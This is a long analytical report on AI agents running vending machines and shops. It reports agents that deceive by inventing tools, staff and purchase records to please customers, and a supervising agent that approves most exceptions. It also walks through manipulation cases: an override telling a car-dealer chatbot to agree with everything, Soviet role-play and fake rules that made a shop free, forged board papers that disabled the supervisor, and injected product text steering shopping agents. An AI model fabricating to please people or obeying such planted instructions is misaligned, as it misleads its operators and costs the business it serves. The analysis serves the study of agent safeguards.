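On these terms the shop received nothing for the credit. The agent's sums from the third stage on are all correct, but it misunderstood what the numbers meant. Store credit is a debt that the shop owes to the customer, yet the agent called the sale an "incredible business investment" and praised the customer for providing capital.

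At the second stage, the agent mistakenly thought it was selling $1,000 of credit for $1,000, and it responded enthusiastically. It was just as enthusiastic when the same $1,000 bought $50,000 of credit. If it had been weighing the price at all, its reaction should have changed.

### A target supplied by the customer

The price may have mattered so little partly because the trust and business scores gave the agent something else to aim at. A customer had asked for these scores, and the agent gave them to whoever it was talking to. The customer who wanted the Cybertruck got 8 out of 10 for trust and 6 for business. The customer who bought the $50,000 of credit got 10 for both, although that was the worst deal for the shop.

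When the agent later reported to Andon Labs on Happy Hour, it listed "massive customer loyalty and trust" first and cited ratings of 9 and 10 that it had produced itself. It was treating these ratings as results, which supports Andon Labs' view that the scores had replaced profit as the target. The excerpts don't prove that the scores caused the bad deals, because Andon Labs found all its agents eager to please, with or without scores.

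In 2023, a customer gave a chatbot a new goal more directly. A Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had put a chatbot based on ChatGPT on its website. GM Authority's *GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1* (2023) reports that a visitor told the chatbot its objective was to agree with everything the customer said. He then offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer took the chatbot offline.

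Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) notes that the agreement wasn't legally binding, so the dealer didn't have to hand over a car. The office agents could do more harm because they could change prices and record credit in a real shop's accounts. The Happy Hour customer was also subtler than the visitor in Watsonville, asking only for two harmless-looking numbers and not trying to change the agent's official goal.

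Other incidents in Andon Labs' report suggest that the agents value approval. One agent set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. An agent running on GPT-5 made up a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and kept insisting that it existed. Another, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, made up a pricing team with four named members. Andon Labs says that almost every deception it found was something an agent made up to please a customer. These agents ran on different companies' models, so a quirk of Claude probably isn't the whole explanation.

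### What the reminder changed

When someone questioned Happy Hour's finances, the agent estimated in its alert to Andon Labs that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It then cancelled orders. It was evidently able to estimate the cost roughly, but it had agreed to the orders without doing so.

The agent accepted the orders and later cancelled them, though nobody had told it anything new about what a Cybertruck costs. This looks like a change in preferences, which a reminder of the profit goal could cause. But the question also made the agent add up the costs, which it had not done before. If it had wanted to make a profit all along, that calculation would have been enough to change its mind.

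Andon Labs' usual reminders leave the same doubt, because they combine the profit goal with a request to consider whether the plan is feasible. To separate the two effects, the company could remind some agents only of the goal and show others only the costs. A general prompt to reflect probably helps less than either. Andon Labs was already asking its agents in a daily message to reflect on their goals and actions, and it still reported deals like these.

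Agents also made some bad decisions without any pressure from customers. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, described on the podcast an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with roughly $1,600 in the bank. When the payment failed, it bought three and was left with about $100. He called this the worst thing it could have done. Backlund thought models lack any sense of saving money for later.

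### Matching the cases to causes

The table lists the causes that fit each case and the missing evidence that would help to choose between them.

| Case | Causes that fit | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Tungsten cubes below cost | Miscalculation, a different goal | The agent's prices for the same cubes with the cost in view |
| $100 for Irn-Bru refused | Poor bargaining | Whether it looked up the price and took the offer seriously |
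| Discounts after the quote | Shifting preferences, a false belief, a different goal | A list of the codes it had really issued, and its answer to the same final price as an opening offer |
| $200 lost to a claimed promise | A false belief | Its answer when told that it had made no such promise |
| Staff discount restored | Shifting preferences, a different goal, a lost record | Whether its earlier decision was in the text it received |
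| Happy Hour credit | Miscalculation, a different goal | The same sale without the scores, and with the debt spelled out |

Shifting preferences could plausibly explain only the two kinds of discount, and perhaps the cancelled Happy Hour orders. We can't check for cyclic preferences in any of these cases, because no customer offered the agent a series of swaps that could expose a cycle. Disagreement between parts of the system is also hard to detect here. Anthropic's first shop had a single agent, so its model calls could contradict one another mainly because they were given different stretches of the history.

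### How typical the incidents were

Anthropic tested one model in one shop. It didn't run a second shop with different instructions, or put a person in charge of the same fridge and customers. So when it says that the agent did worse than a human manager would have, it is relying on its own expectations. That is reasonable for a $1 Cybertruck, but it is harder to know how many free snacks a human shopkeeper would have given persistent colleagues.

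Andon Labs had more machines and more models, but different offices had different customers, and its report doesn't break down losses by model. The founders said on the podcast that Grok, xAI's model, seemed harder to trick than Claude, but they had no measurements to support this. They also thought people at xAI might be trying more sophisticated tricks because the simple ones failed. If so, counting successful tricks would understate the difference between the two models.

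The customers were also unusual. Anthropic's employees tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Petersson suspected that shops in AI companies' offices were less realistic than Andon Labs' own simulation. Backlund wasn't so sure, because he expected people to mess with any agent they could talk to. Petersson replied that they wouldn't if they didn't know an AI was running the machine. That will be hard to hide in a shop that invites customers to chat.

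Incidents also become public because they are funny, and refusals rarely are. Of these cases, only the Watsonville chatbot has a published count of failed attempts. Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, reports that 99% of 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things failed. Aharon Horwitz ran the company that sold the chatbot, so he had a reason to present it well, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that it had often refused. A reporter for The Autopian also asked another dealer's chatbot from the same company for a $1 electric Chevrolet, without success.

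A 99% refusal rate still leaves about 30 successes, and it gives a shop limited protection if customers can keep trying without penalty. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, a customer who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Neither Anthropic's report on the first phase nor Andon Labs' safety report gives the number of requests for discounts and free goods that the agents turned down, so a refusal rate can't be calculated from either.

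## The redesign of Anthropic's shop, before and after

In its report on the first shop, Anthropic predicted that firmer prompts, better search tools and a customer database would fix many of the agent's mistakes. It made these changes later in 2025, together with several others.

When Anthropic reported on this second phase in December 2025, the shop had two machines in San Francisco and branches in New York and London. Weeks with a loss had become rare. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the company's chart shows a profit every week from October. The agent had become good at honest business, such as finding suppliers and setting prices that left a margin, but some employees could still talk it into bad ideas.

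### What each change altered

A repair can change what a shop system wants, what it knows, which options it has, or how its parts fit together.

| Change | What it mainly altered | What the agent could or had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5, in place of Sonnet 3.7 | Possibly what it wants, and its skill | Reason better about the same shop |
| Purchase costs always in view | What it knows | See what an item cost before pricing it |
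| Customer records | What it knows | Look up customers, orders and deliveries |
| Payment links | Which options it has | Collect the money before ordering |
| Research before each quote | What it knows | Check price and delivery time first |
| A merchandise agent | How the parts fit together | Leave T-shirts and hats to a specialist |
| A supervising agent | How the parts fit together | Meet targets and ask for approval |
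| Firmer prompts | What the operator tells it to want | Follow stronger instructions on discounts |

The newer models are the hardest change to classify because training affects both a model's inclinations and its skill. Anthropic didn't train a model specifically for shopkeeping in either phase. A newer model wasn't enough by itself, since the Happy Hour agent that sold $50,000 of credit also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

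Showing the agent its costs was an imperfect test of whether it had underpriced the tungsten cubes because it didn't know what they cost or to please people. In phase two the shop made a profit on some kinds of cube, but part of the improvement may have come from lower costs, because Andon Labs had also bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. Hats with the shop's own brand name sold at a loss of about 50%, by The Decoder's reading, and Anthropic isn't sure why they were so cheap.

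A customer cost the first shop $200 by inventing an earlier promise. Customer records could help an agent check a claim like that, but only if the agent looks it up. Payment links protect the shop from customers who order something unusual and then don't pay, but they don't stop it from selling below cost. If a cube costs the shop $80 and the customer pays $60 in advance, the shop still loses $20.

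In phase two, Anthropic instructed the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting, using research tools that by then included a web browser. Anthropic counts this rule among its most effective changes. Prices rose and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic. The rule should also have made the agent's quotes more consistent, and so made the agent more coherent without changing its goal, because two customers asking for the same thing would get prices based on a supplier's actual price instead of two separate guesses. But the rule was only an instruction, so the agent could in principle skip the check.

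The merchandise agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom goods. Its bestseller was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo, which had a profit margin of more than 40%. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked well partly because its job didn't overlap with that of Claudius, the original shopkeeper. A clear division also makes conflict between the agents less likely, since a customer can't get a price from one and then ask the other for a better one.

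Andon Labs also split Claudius into several branches that ran side by side, each with the history of its own conversation and some shared memory. Axel Backlund explained in a 2026 interview with the AI engineering podcast Latent Space that a single agent had struggled to jump between ten Slack conversations at once. Each branch could concentrate on its own customer, but it saw less of what the others were doing, so there were more ways for them to contradict one another.

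Anthropic says firmer prompts helped with the unwise discounts. The first shop's prompt already included an instruction to make a profit, so the new wording didn't add a new goal. It may have given the old goal more weight or worked as a narrow rule against discounts. The agent's response to requests for other favours would show which.

### The supervising agent

Andon Labs added a supervising agent because Claudius wasn't putting the shop's finances first. Lukas Petersson told Latent Space that a helpful assistant naturally says yes when someone asks for a free item. Andon Labs therefore instructed the new agent, a CEO named Seymour Cash, to always put profit first.

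Seymour set goals for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius reported back in a Slack channel. In one message, Seymour praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and said the shop was $12,287.25 short of its quarterly target of $15,000. The shop had taken $2,649.20, so the real gap was $12,350.80. A bigger problem is that the target was for revenue, which a shop can raise by selling at a loss.

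The same message did contain two rules that protected profit. Every financial decision needed the CEO's approval, and no item could have a margin below 50%. If the margin is profit as a share of the price, a cube that cost $80 would have to sell for at least $160. But the rules were only instructions in a chat, so they worked only if the agents followed them.

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. Seymour denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or about 89% of the total.

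A high approval rate doesn't prove that Seymour was lax. Some requests were probably fair, such as refunds for orders that never came, and Claudius may have stopped passing on hopeless ones. It is more worrying that the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled, because Anthropic says the shop gave up the revenue entirely in both cases.

The losses could move from discounts to refunds and store credit because a shop has several ways to give a customer the same favour. Suppose someone wants $20 off a $100 cube. The agent can charge $80, charge $100 and refund $20, or charge $100 and add $20 of store credit. The customer gets much the same benefit each way, but only the first counts as a discount. An agent that is inclined to please customers but has been told to cut discounts can do both by giving a refund. If it refunds the whole price, the shop loses more than the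 discount would have cost.

Whether the shop gained overall depends on how much each kind of concession cost it before. Let *D*, *G*, *R* and *C* be its weekly losses from discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits before Seymour arrived. If the average size of each concession stayed the same, the losses afterwards were

0.2*D* + 0.5*G* + 3*R* + 2*C*.

The total falls only if 0.8*D* + 0.5*G* is greater than 2*R* + *C*. If weekly losses *D*, *G*, *R* and *C* started at $100, $40, $30 and $20, the total would fall from $190 to $170. If refunds (*R*) started at $50 instead of $30, it would rise from $210 to $230.

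Anthropic didn't publish these amounts. It also gave counts rather than rates, so some of the extra refunds may reflect higher sales. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour.

Backlund described how the supervision failed. Seymour would begin by defending the margins. Claudius would reply that this customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to an exception. Their views converged as they kept talking. Seymour was therefore hearing the customer's case from an agent that already supported the discount.

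Both agents also ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots. In the company's video *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a speaker calls the two roles "just too similar." A supervisor catches more of a clerk's mistakes when it doesn't tend to make the same ones. If a clerk wrongly accepts 30% of bad requests and an independent supervisor wrongly approves 30% of those, only 9% get through, but all 30% get through if every request that fools the clerk also fools the supervisor.

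Petersson suspects that long conversations made this worse, because the agents filled their context windows with their own messages and drifted back to acting like helpful assistants. On some nights they chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence," which Anthropic eventually stopped with firmer prompts. His explanation is plausible, but neither company reported trying a supervisor that ran on a different model.

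Requiring every part to approve a trade can stop a shop from trading in circles, but it can't stop a giveaway that every part approves. Anthropic concluded that the procedures had helped, but that the CEO hadn't helped much and might have been a hindrance.

### What still went wrong

An engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the midpoint of the wholesale prices it had found. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere. If the price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it fell, the customer would pay the shop. A change of $0.15 a pound in either direction would have meant a payment of $60.

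On those figures the contract wasn't an obvious giveaway, although the shop was taking on a risk without charging for it. The bigger problem was that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and neither agent noticed. Seymour cancelled the plan when another employee mentioned the law. An agent with a steady goal and a false belief would have done that, but so would an agent that agrees with whoever spoke last.

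The vote on the CEO's name also went wrong. One employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg," and Claudius believed this without evidence. The employee then suggested adding a colleague's name to the title. Claudius lost track of what the vote was for and announced that the colleague was now the actual CEO. Petersson recalled another participant who claimed that Tim Cook, then head of Apple, had spoken for all his employees, which added 164,000 votes.

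According to Anthropic, the people overseeing the project had to take back control, while Petersson remembers the human CEO resigning the next day. The Decoder describes the incident as a coup against Seymour, but in Anthropic's account Seymour was due to take the job and had not yet started. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how well Seymour supervised, but it shows that customers could change who the agent thought was in charge. The operator could prevent this mistake by keeping appointments out of the chat.

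Employees also tried to buy gold bars below market value to resell. Seeing the purchase cost wouldn't fully protect the shop, because a price above cost can still be below the reservation price. Anthropic mentions no completed sale.

Another case shows how weak a rule in a message can be. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Claudius said the CEO would have to approve the offer anyway, but only after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

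Newer models have reduced some of these problems, according to Backlund. By mid-2026 Claudius was quoting prices that were too low less often, and Seymour had moved on to new projects such as a mystery box. But the agents could still interfere with each other. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout, didn't see the message in time, and finished the order. Both agents were trying to get the item, so the problem was the timing of their messages, not conflicting goals. A lock that let only one agent buy at a time would have prevented it.

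Lichtenberg reports similar trouble with Vendo, a later Andon Labs agent. The agent refused a request backed by a forged letter, but when it had dozens of requests at once, it recorded some items as bought when they weren't.

### How much credit the redesign deserves

Anthropic changed the shop while it was running, often making several changes at once. It says there was no clean boundary between the phases and that it kept altering the system throughout. During phase two it also changed the model, opened new branches and added popular products. Testing every combination of the eight changes in the table would take 256 versions of the shop. A simpler experiment would compare the full design with eight versions that each lack one change, but customers would still need to make similar requests of all nine.

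The customers may have changed too. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would reduce discounts even if the agent were no firmer. If requests fell by half and the agent granted them only 40% as often as before, for example, discounts would fall by 80%, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months the vending machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring." That may be because the agent had improved or because customers had stopped trying to fool it.

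Discounts fell, but refunds and store credits rose. This suggests that many customers were still getting concessions in other forms, unless sales had grown enough to account for the rise. Customers getting tired of asking for favours can't explain all of these changes, because refunds and store credits should then have fallen too.

Andon Labs' staff also continued to deliver goods and fill the shelves, and Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human support, including help getting out of awkward situations with customers. The profits therefore resulted from the work of both the agents and the people helping them.

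The research rule is the change most likely to have helped, because the agent's behaviour changed as intended. It checked prices and delivery times, then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates. The evidence for Seymour is weaker. According to Anthropic's video, the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and their underlying architecture changed, but that timing doesn't show that Seymour was a cause, and the written report expresses doubt that Seymour helped. Wall Street Journal reporters later tried the setups from both phases in their newsroom, with customers who had not yet lost interest.

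### Limits outside the model

Prompts and supervising agents work only as long as a model complies with them. An operator can also put limits in ordinary program code, which blocks any action the model proposes that would break those limits.

The simplest limit for a shop is a price floor, a stored minimum below which the code rejects any sale, whatever the customer says. The minimum should be the reservation price, the lowest price at which the shop is better off selling an item than keeping it, but a shop often knows only what it paid. A floor set at cost lets the shop sell too cheaply when another customer would pay more, and stops it from clearing stock below cost when nobody else wants it.

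*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested hard limits of this kind against 50 simulated hostile buyers. The seller opened at 180 and wasn't allowed to go below 90, and the buyers could pay up to 120. Without controls, a seller running on GPT-5.4-mini reached a deal in 94% of negotiations, but it did so without breaking a rule in only 12%. With the controls, that 12% rose to 96%. If the seller proposed a price under 90, the code replaced it with 90 and checked the new offer before sending it.

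When the seller ran on another model, Qwen-plus, blocking bad offers was also enough to prevent every violation, but only 60% of negotiations ended in a valid deal. Replacing the bad offers raised that to 94%. The floor prevents exploitation but doesn't make the seller a better bargainer, so a buyer who could pay 120 can still get the item for 90 by continuing to push.

Such limits also cover only the failures their designers thought of. In a second experiment, Shi, Liu and colleagues also counted other violations, such as revealing payment details. With the hard limits alone, a violation got through in 57% of negotiations with hostile buyers. Adding three privacy rules, which the system had derived from earlier failures and then tested, reduced this to 31%. Using a rule from each of 26 candidate families reduced it to 29%, but blocked legitimate steps in 13% of harmless negotiations. The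 experiment was a stress test that used a deliberately vulnerable seller to find the rules, so normal sellers may break fewer of them.

Some designers don't let the model set prices. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system for freight brokers in which a formula calculates every offer and the model only turns it into a message. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated online business, sets its suppliers' prices with fixed code because a persuasive agent could talk a model-run supplier into selling below its minimum price.

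Human approval is another limit outside the model. In phase two, Anthropic withheld a payment interface from Claudius so it always had to check with a person before buying. This can stop an absurd purchase, but it doesn't stop the agent from selling existing stock too cheaply. Reviewers can also start approving out of habit, and if they approve nearly everything, they add as little protection as Seymour did. An SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot wrote in September 2026 that Luna, Andon Labs' store agent, still needed people to "rubber stamp" its decisions.

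The newsroom version of Claudius was allowed to place orders of up to $80, yet it ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Thirteen $80 orders add up to $1,040, so spending limits have to cover the total as well as each order.

### Signed payment mandates

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for agents that shop on a person's behalf. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms backed the launch, including Mastercard and PayPal. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its sign-in standards, has since taken over the core specification work, according to AP2.

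The protocol relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. If someone changes a mandate after the user signs it, the signature no longer matches. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase with the user present roughly as follows:

1. The shopping agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs a record of the order and its price.
2. The user sees the final order on a screen that no language model controls and signs two mandates, one for the order and one for the payment.
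3. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate before releasing them.
4. The merchant checks that the order mandate matches the order it signed, and then takes the payment.

Under AP2, a user who will be away signs a set of conditions in advance, and the agent signs the final order. The merchant and the payment firms check that the order meets the conditions. These checks must run in fixed code, even if the companies use AI agents for the rest of their work. AP2 recommends that advance permission expire as soon as the task allows, and it bars an agent from using the same permission for several purchases.

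The agent can choose anything the conditions allow. Suppose a user authorises running shoes in a certain size for up to $100. The agent can buy a poor pair for $99 when a better one costs $70, and every signature will be valid. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) notes more generally that the protocol secures what the agent does but not how it decides.

Later in the year, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reported tests of this gap in which text in product descriptions steered shopping agents into purchases that passed every check but didn't match the user's request. Three kinds of attack succeeded in 56% to 90% of attempts against the default models in the protocol's sample agents. The paper proposes a defence that treats the user's signed request as a limit on what the agent may do, without trying to judge whether the merchant's description is honest.

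Mandates would have done little to protect Claudius, because it was usually the seller and AP2 makes the merchant responsible for its prices and discounts. If a shop agent prices a cube at $1, the merchant's signature proves that the shop made the offer, which would make the offer harder to withdraw.

### More coherent, or only more constrained

If a shop can't sell below cost, nobody can talk it into doing so. The system may have become more coherent, or it may still be incoherent but have fewer ways to lose money.

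A well-known economics experiment supports the case for "only more constrained." In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers but couldn't sell below cost or pay more than an item was worth to them. Those limits were enough to bring the market's efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved, close to 100%. The random programs had no goals, so a market can produce a good result without coherent traders.

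The result has limits for a shopkeeper, who cares about the shop's own profit. If a cube costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer, a sale at any price in between creates the same total gain of $40, but at $61 the seller gets only $1 of it. A random seller with a price floor would avoid a loss on each sale but would still charge two similar customers very different prices for no reason.

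The models also remained inclined toward the behavior the controls were meant to stop. In another test by Shi, Liu and colleagues, the code rejected and replaced 75 proposals over 50 negotiations, so the seller was still trying to do what the rules forbade and only the code prevented it. Seymour's rules were softer, and the concessions there seem to have moved from discounts to refunds and credits.

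The argument that the redesign made the shop more coherent treats the whole system as the agent, including the scaffold that contains the price floor. The floor rejects any lower price, however the customer words the request and however long they press, which removes one source of inconsistency in the shop's behaviour. Requiring a person's impulses to match their considered choices would be a harsh standard for coherence, since many people keep to a budget because they don't trust themselves in a shop. Elliott Thornley's defence against money pumps also restricts choice, since it forbids the agent from taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

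Katja Grace's example of parked cars helps explain the disagreement. The cars look alike from outside, but the couple in only one of them is in conflict. Similarly, a price floor makes a shop's sales consistent even though its model and code still conflict. That conflict will matter when a customer asks for something the floor doesn't cover.

For the shop's principal, the most useful test of a new rule is therefore whether it stops the losses or only moves them. A price floor combined with unlimited refunds only moves them, because the agent can sell a cube for $100 and then refund the money. A better rule would set a minimum on what the shop keeps after all discounts, refunds, credits and free extras. That would make the whole system consistent about profit over a much wider range of requests, even if the model were still as inclined to give customers what they ask for.

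In Anthropic's redesign, visible costs and the research rule gave the agent facts it needed to pursue profit consistently, while Seymour's approval rule restricted discounts but not other concessions. To find out whether the model itself has changed, an operator could lift the limits in a copy of the shop and see whether the giveaways return. Backlund's remark that Claudius now needs less supervision over prices suggests that fewer giveaways would return, but he gave no figures, and Andon Labs hasn't reported such a test.

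## Tests by journalists and by the public

The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried both versions of Anthropic's shop over three weeks, starting in mid-November 2025. The reporter Joanna Stern stocked the machine and described the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

The machine was a cabinet with a large fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no sensors or door locks, so Claudius relied entirely on Stern's records to track the stock, and customers paid on the honor system. Claudius's task, set in its system prompt, was to make a profit by selling popular wholesale products.

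### The first week

In the first version, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 without a supervising agent. It followed the rules strictly while only a handful of people were in its Slack channel. The Journal then gave nearly 70 journalists access to the channel.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter at the Journal, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, standing in the basement of Moscow State University. After several hours and more than 140 messages, Claudius went along with the story and announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All," which was supposed to last one day. Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, then made up a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat. He told Claudius that it was breaking this rule and had to stop charging for goods, and Claudius set every price to zero.

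That week Claudius also agreed to buy several bottles of wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5, after someone persuaded it that the PlayStation was for marketing. It gave them all away when they arrived, and by then it was more than $1,000 in the red. An earlier headline on Slashdot puts the loss in the hundreds of dollars, possibly because the Journal returned the PlayStation. Claudius could spend only $80 on one order, and a PlayStation costs several times that, so a person probably approved the purchase.

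Claudius may have been fooled later in the week because more people were trying, rather than because it had become easier to fool. If each journalist had an independent 3% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would rise from 14% with five journalists to 88% with 70. One success was enough to ruin the shop, because Barry's trick changed the price for everybody.

Barry gave Claudius a false belief about its obligations. It is less clear whether Claudius believed the Soviet story or was playing along, as language models often do with fiction. Its orders still went to the newsroom rather than Moscow, which suggests that it was playing along, but the ordering tools may have filled in the address automatically. One way to check would be to replay the exchange and ask Claudius, in a separate conversation, where the machine stood.

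### How forged papers reached the supervisor

After a week, the Journal switched to the redesigned shop, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then Long came back with forged documents, which passed through the system like this:

1. Long showed Claudius a PDF claiming that the shop was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, with a mission that included fun for the Journal's staff. She also supplied minutes of a board meeting that named people in the Slack channel as directors.
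2. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour.
3. Seymour was unsettled by the news and talked it over with Claudius.
4. Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine became free again.

Stern thought the papers looked official but were obviously AI-generated. They should also have seemed suspicious because they removed the one agent that could have stopped the giveaway. But Seymour heard about the board from Claudius and discussed its doubts with Claudius, and Stern mentions no other source that Seymour consulted.

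A supervisor learns little from a clerk who passes on real and forged papers alike. Suppose that 1% of the board papers customers show the clerk are genuine, and that the clerk reports all the genuine ones and 80% of the forgeries. When a report arrives, the chance that the papers are genuine is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2%.

The supervisor should therefore be almost as doubtful as before. Asking the clerk again won't help if the clerk would give the same answer either way.

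An independent check is much more informative. Suppose the supervisor can ask the operator, who would confirm 95% of genuine decisions and mistakenly confirm 1% of forged ones. A confirmation would raise the chance that the papers are genuine from 1.2% to about 55%, and a denial would cut it to less than 0.1%.

In Anthropic's own office, Seymour seemed to share Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A different model wouldn't have solved the newsroom problem, since it would have received the same report, but it might have been more sceptical. A supervisor can also refuse a request in a document without verifying the document. Seymour could have kept charging until the operator changed its instructions, because the profit goal came from the operator and not from any board.

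### Why the shop gave way

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules because its context window had filled up with instructions and conversations. If so, a copy with an empty history should reject the forged papers, and a copy with a long but harmless history should accept them. The long history needs to be harmless because Long's 140 messages both filled the context window and put pressure on the agent. Year-long simulations give better evidence about memory than a newsroom test can.

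Logan Graham of Anthropic gave another explanation, that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's customers use. Replaying the same conversations with a customer version would test this. Missing guardrails could explain why Claudius offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes for the staff. They explain the free snacks less obviously, because a ban on weapons wouldn't stop an agent from giving away stock.

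Operators usually explain that training to be helpful makes agents too eager to please. If so, Claudius should favour customers. An investigator could forge one set of papers to make everything free and another, equally convincing, to double the prices. An agent that accepts only the first is probably trying to please customers, while one that accepts both trusts documents too readily. More than one of these explanations could be right, and Stern's article doesn't report any such tests.

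Graham also said that earlier models would have done far worse. He may be right, but the newsroom trial can't confirm it, because the second version had a supervisor as well as a new model and faced customers who had already practised for a week. Stern also doesn't give the number of failed attempts for either version or a separate loss for the second.

### Would a person have been fooled?

The forged papers might have fooled a human shopkeeper too. Criminals often trick employees in a similar way, by posing as a manager, a lawyer or a supplier and asking for a payment. The FBI calls this business email compromise. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about it in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint.

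These figures show that false messages cost businesses a great deal even when people are in charge. They don't show that people are as easy to fool as Claudius, because the FBI counts complaints, not the many attempts employees ignored. The newsroom forgery should also have been easier to spot than most. A fraudster usually imitates a routine payment, whereas Long's papers were instructions for a shop to stop charging, and the people who brought them stood to benefit. Most human shopkeepers would probably have called the owner first.

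A human clerk would also have remembered that Long had tried to trick them with the Soviet story the week before, and would have been wary of anything she brought in. Claudius may have had no record of that episode when the second version started, so its trust in her could have come from missing information as much as from poor judgment.

A bookkeeper who is tricked into paying a thief instead of a supplier can still have consistent goals. Likewise, if Claudius and Seymour believed the papers, they may have been trying to do what the shop's owner wanted, so the giveaway is weak evidence of incoherence. It would be stronger evidence if they had kept giving things away after learning that the papers were forged. The Soviet story is a better candidate for incoherence, because a machine's age and location don't change whether its owner wants a profit.

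Companies back up employees' judgment with other safeguards against this kind of fraud. The FBI advises companies to confirm payment requests in person or by phone, using a number they looked up themselves. Seymour similarly needed a way to reach the operator without going through Claudius.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened a shop to the public on 10 April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna's task was to make a profit. Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' businesses as composite agents, each with a lead agent and sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

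A customer at Andon Market picks up a corded phone, tells Luna what they are buying and pays on an iPad, while a human clerk looks after the shop floor. This gives customers less opportunity to keep pressuring the agent than a Slack channel that is open all day does.

Some customers still tried to bargain. PYMNTS reports that one offered to make a YouTube video about the shop for a discount and received a free sweatshirt. When an NBC News reporter tried the same approach to get a candle, Luna refused.

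The sweatshirt was a bad deal for the shop only if it was worth more than the video. Refusing NBC a free candle looks inconsistent with that deal, but there may have been a good reason for it, since NBC would probably have run its story anyway. Two decisions aren't enough to tell whether the agent was inconsistent, so an investigator would have to make both offers many times, changing only who was asking.

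The clerk who came late to 17 of 23 shifts seems to have taken advantage of Luna for longer than any customer did. The clerk also left work during shifts and charged snacks to the store's credit card, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. Stan reports that Luna responded for months with warnings and extra training but took no action under the contract. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said a human boss would probably have fired the clerk much sooner.

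Luna recommended dismissal after it looked up its own attendance policy, which suggests that the main problem was a lost record. But Andon Labs had also asked whether the clerk was still a good fit, and that question may have hinted at the answer. The company could have tested which of these mattered by showing Luna the policy and the attendance record without asking anything.

*On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog written in Luna's voice, describes Luna's dealings with suppliers. It includes complaints about suppliers who stopped replying, but mentions none who took money and failed to deliver. Luna had also arranged for local artists to sell work on consignment. Under consignment, a shop usually pays the artist only once a piece sells, so it can't lose much by choosing badly.

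Luna made many of its mistakes without anyone misleading it. It ordered too many candles and had trouble with staff schedules. It also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. Carson told *IEEE Spectrum*, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought that was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* put the early loss at about $13,000. By September the shop had used $40,000 of its budget. Five months of rent would come to $37,500, so if Luna pays the rent from that budget, rent may matter as much as the cost of running the model.

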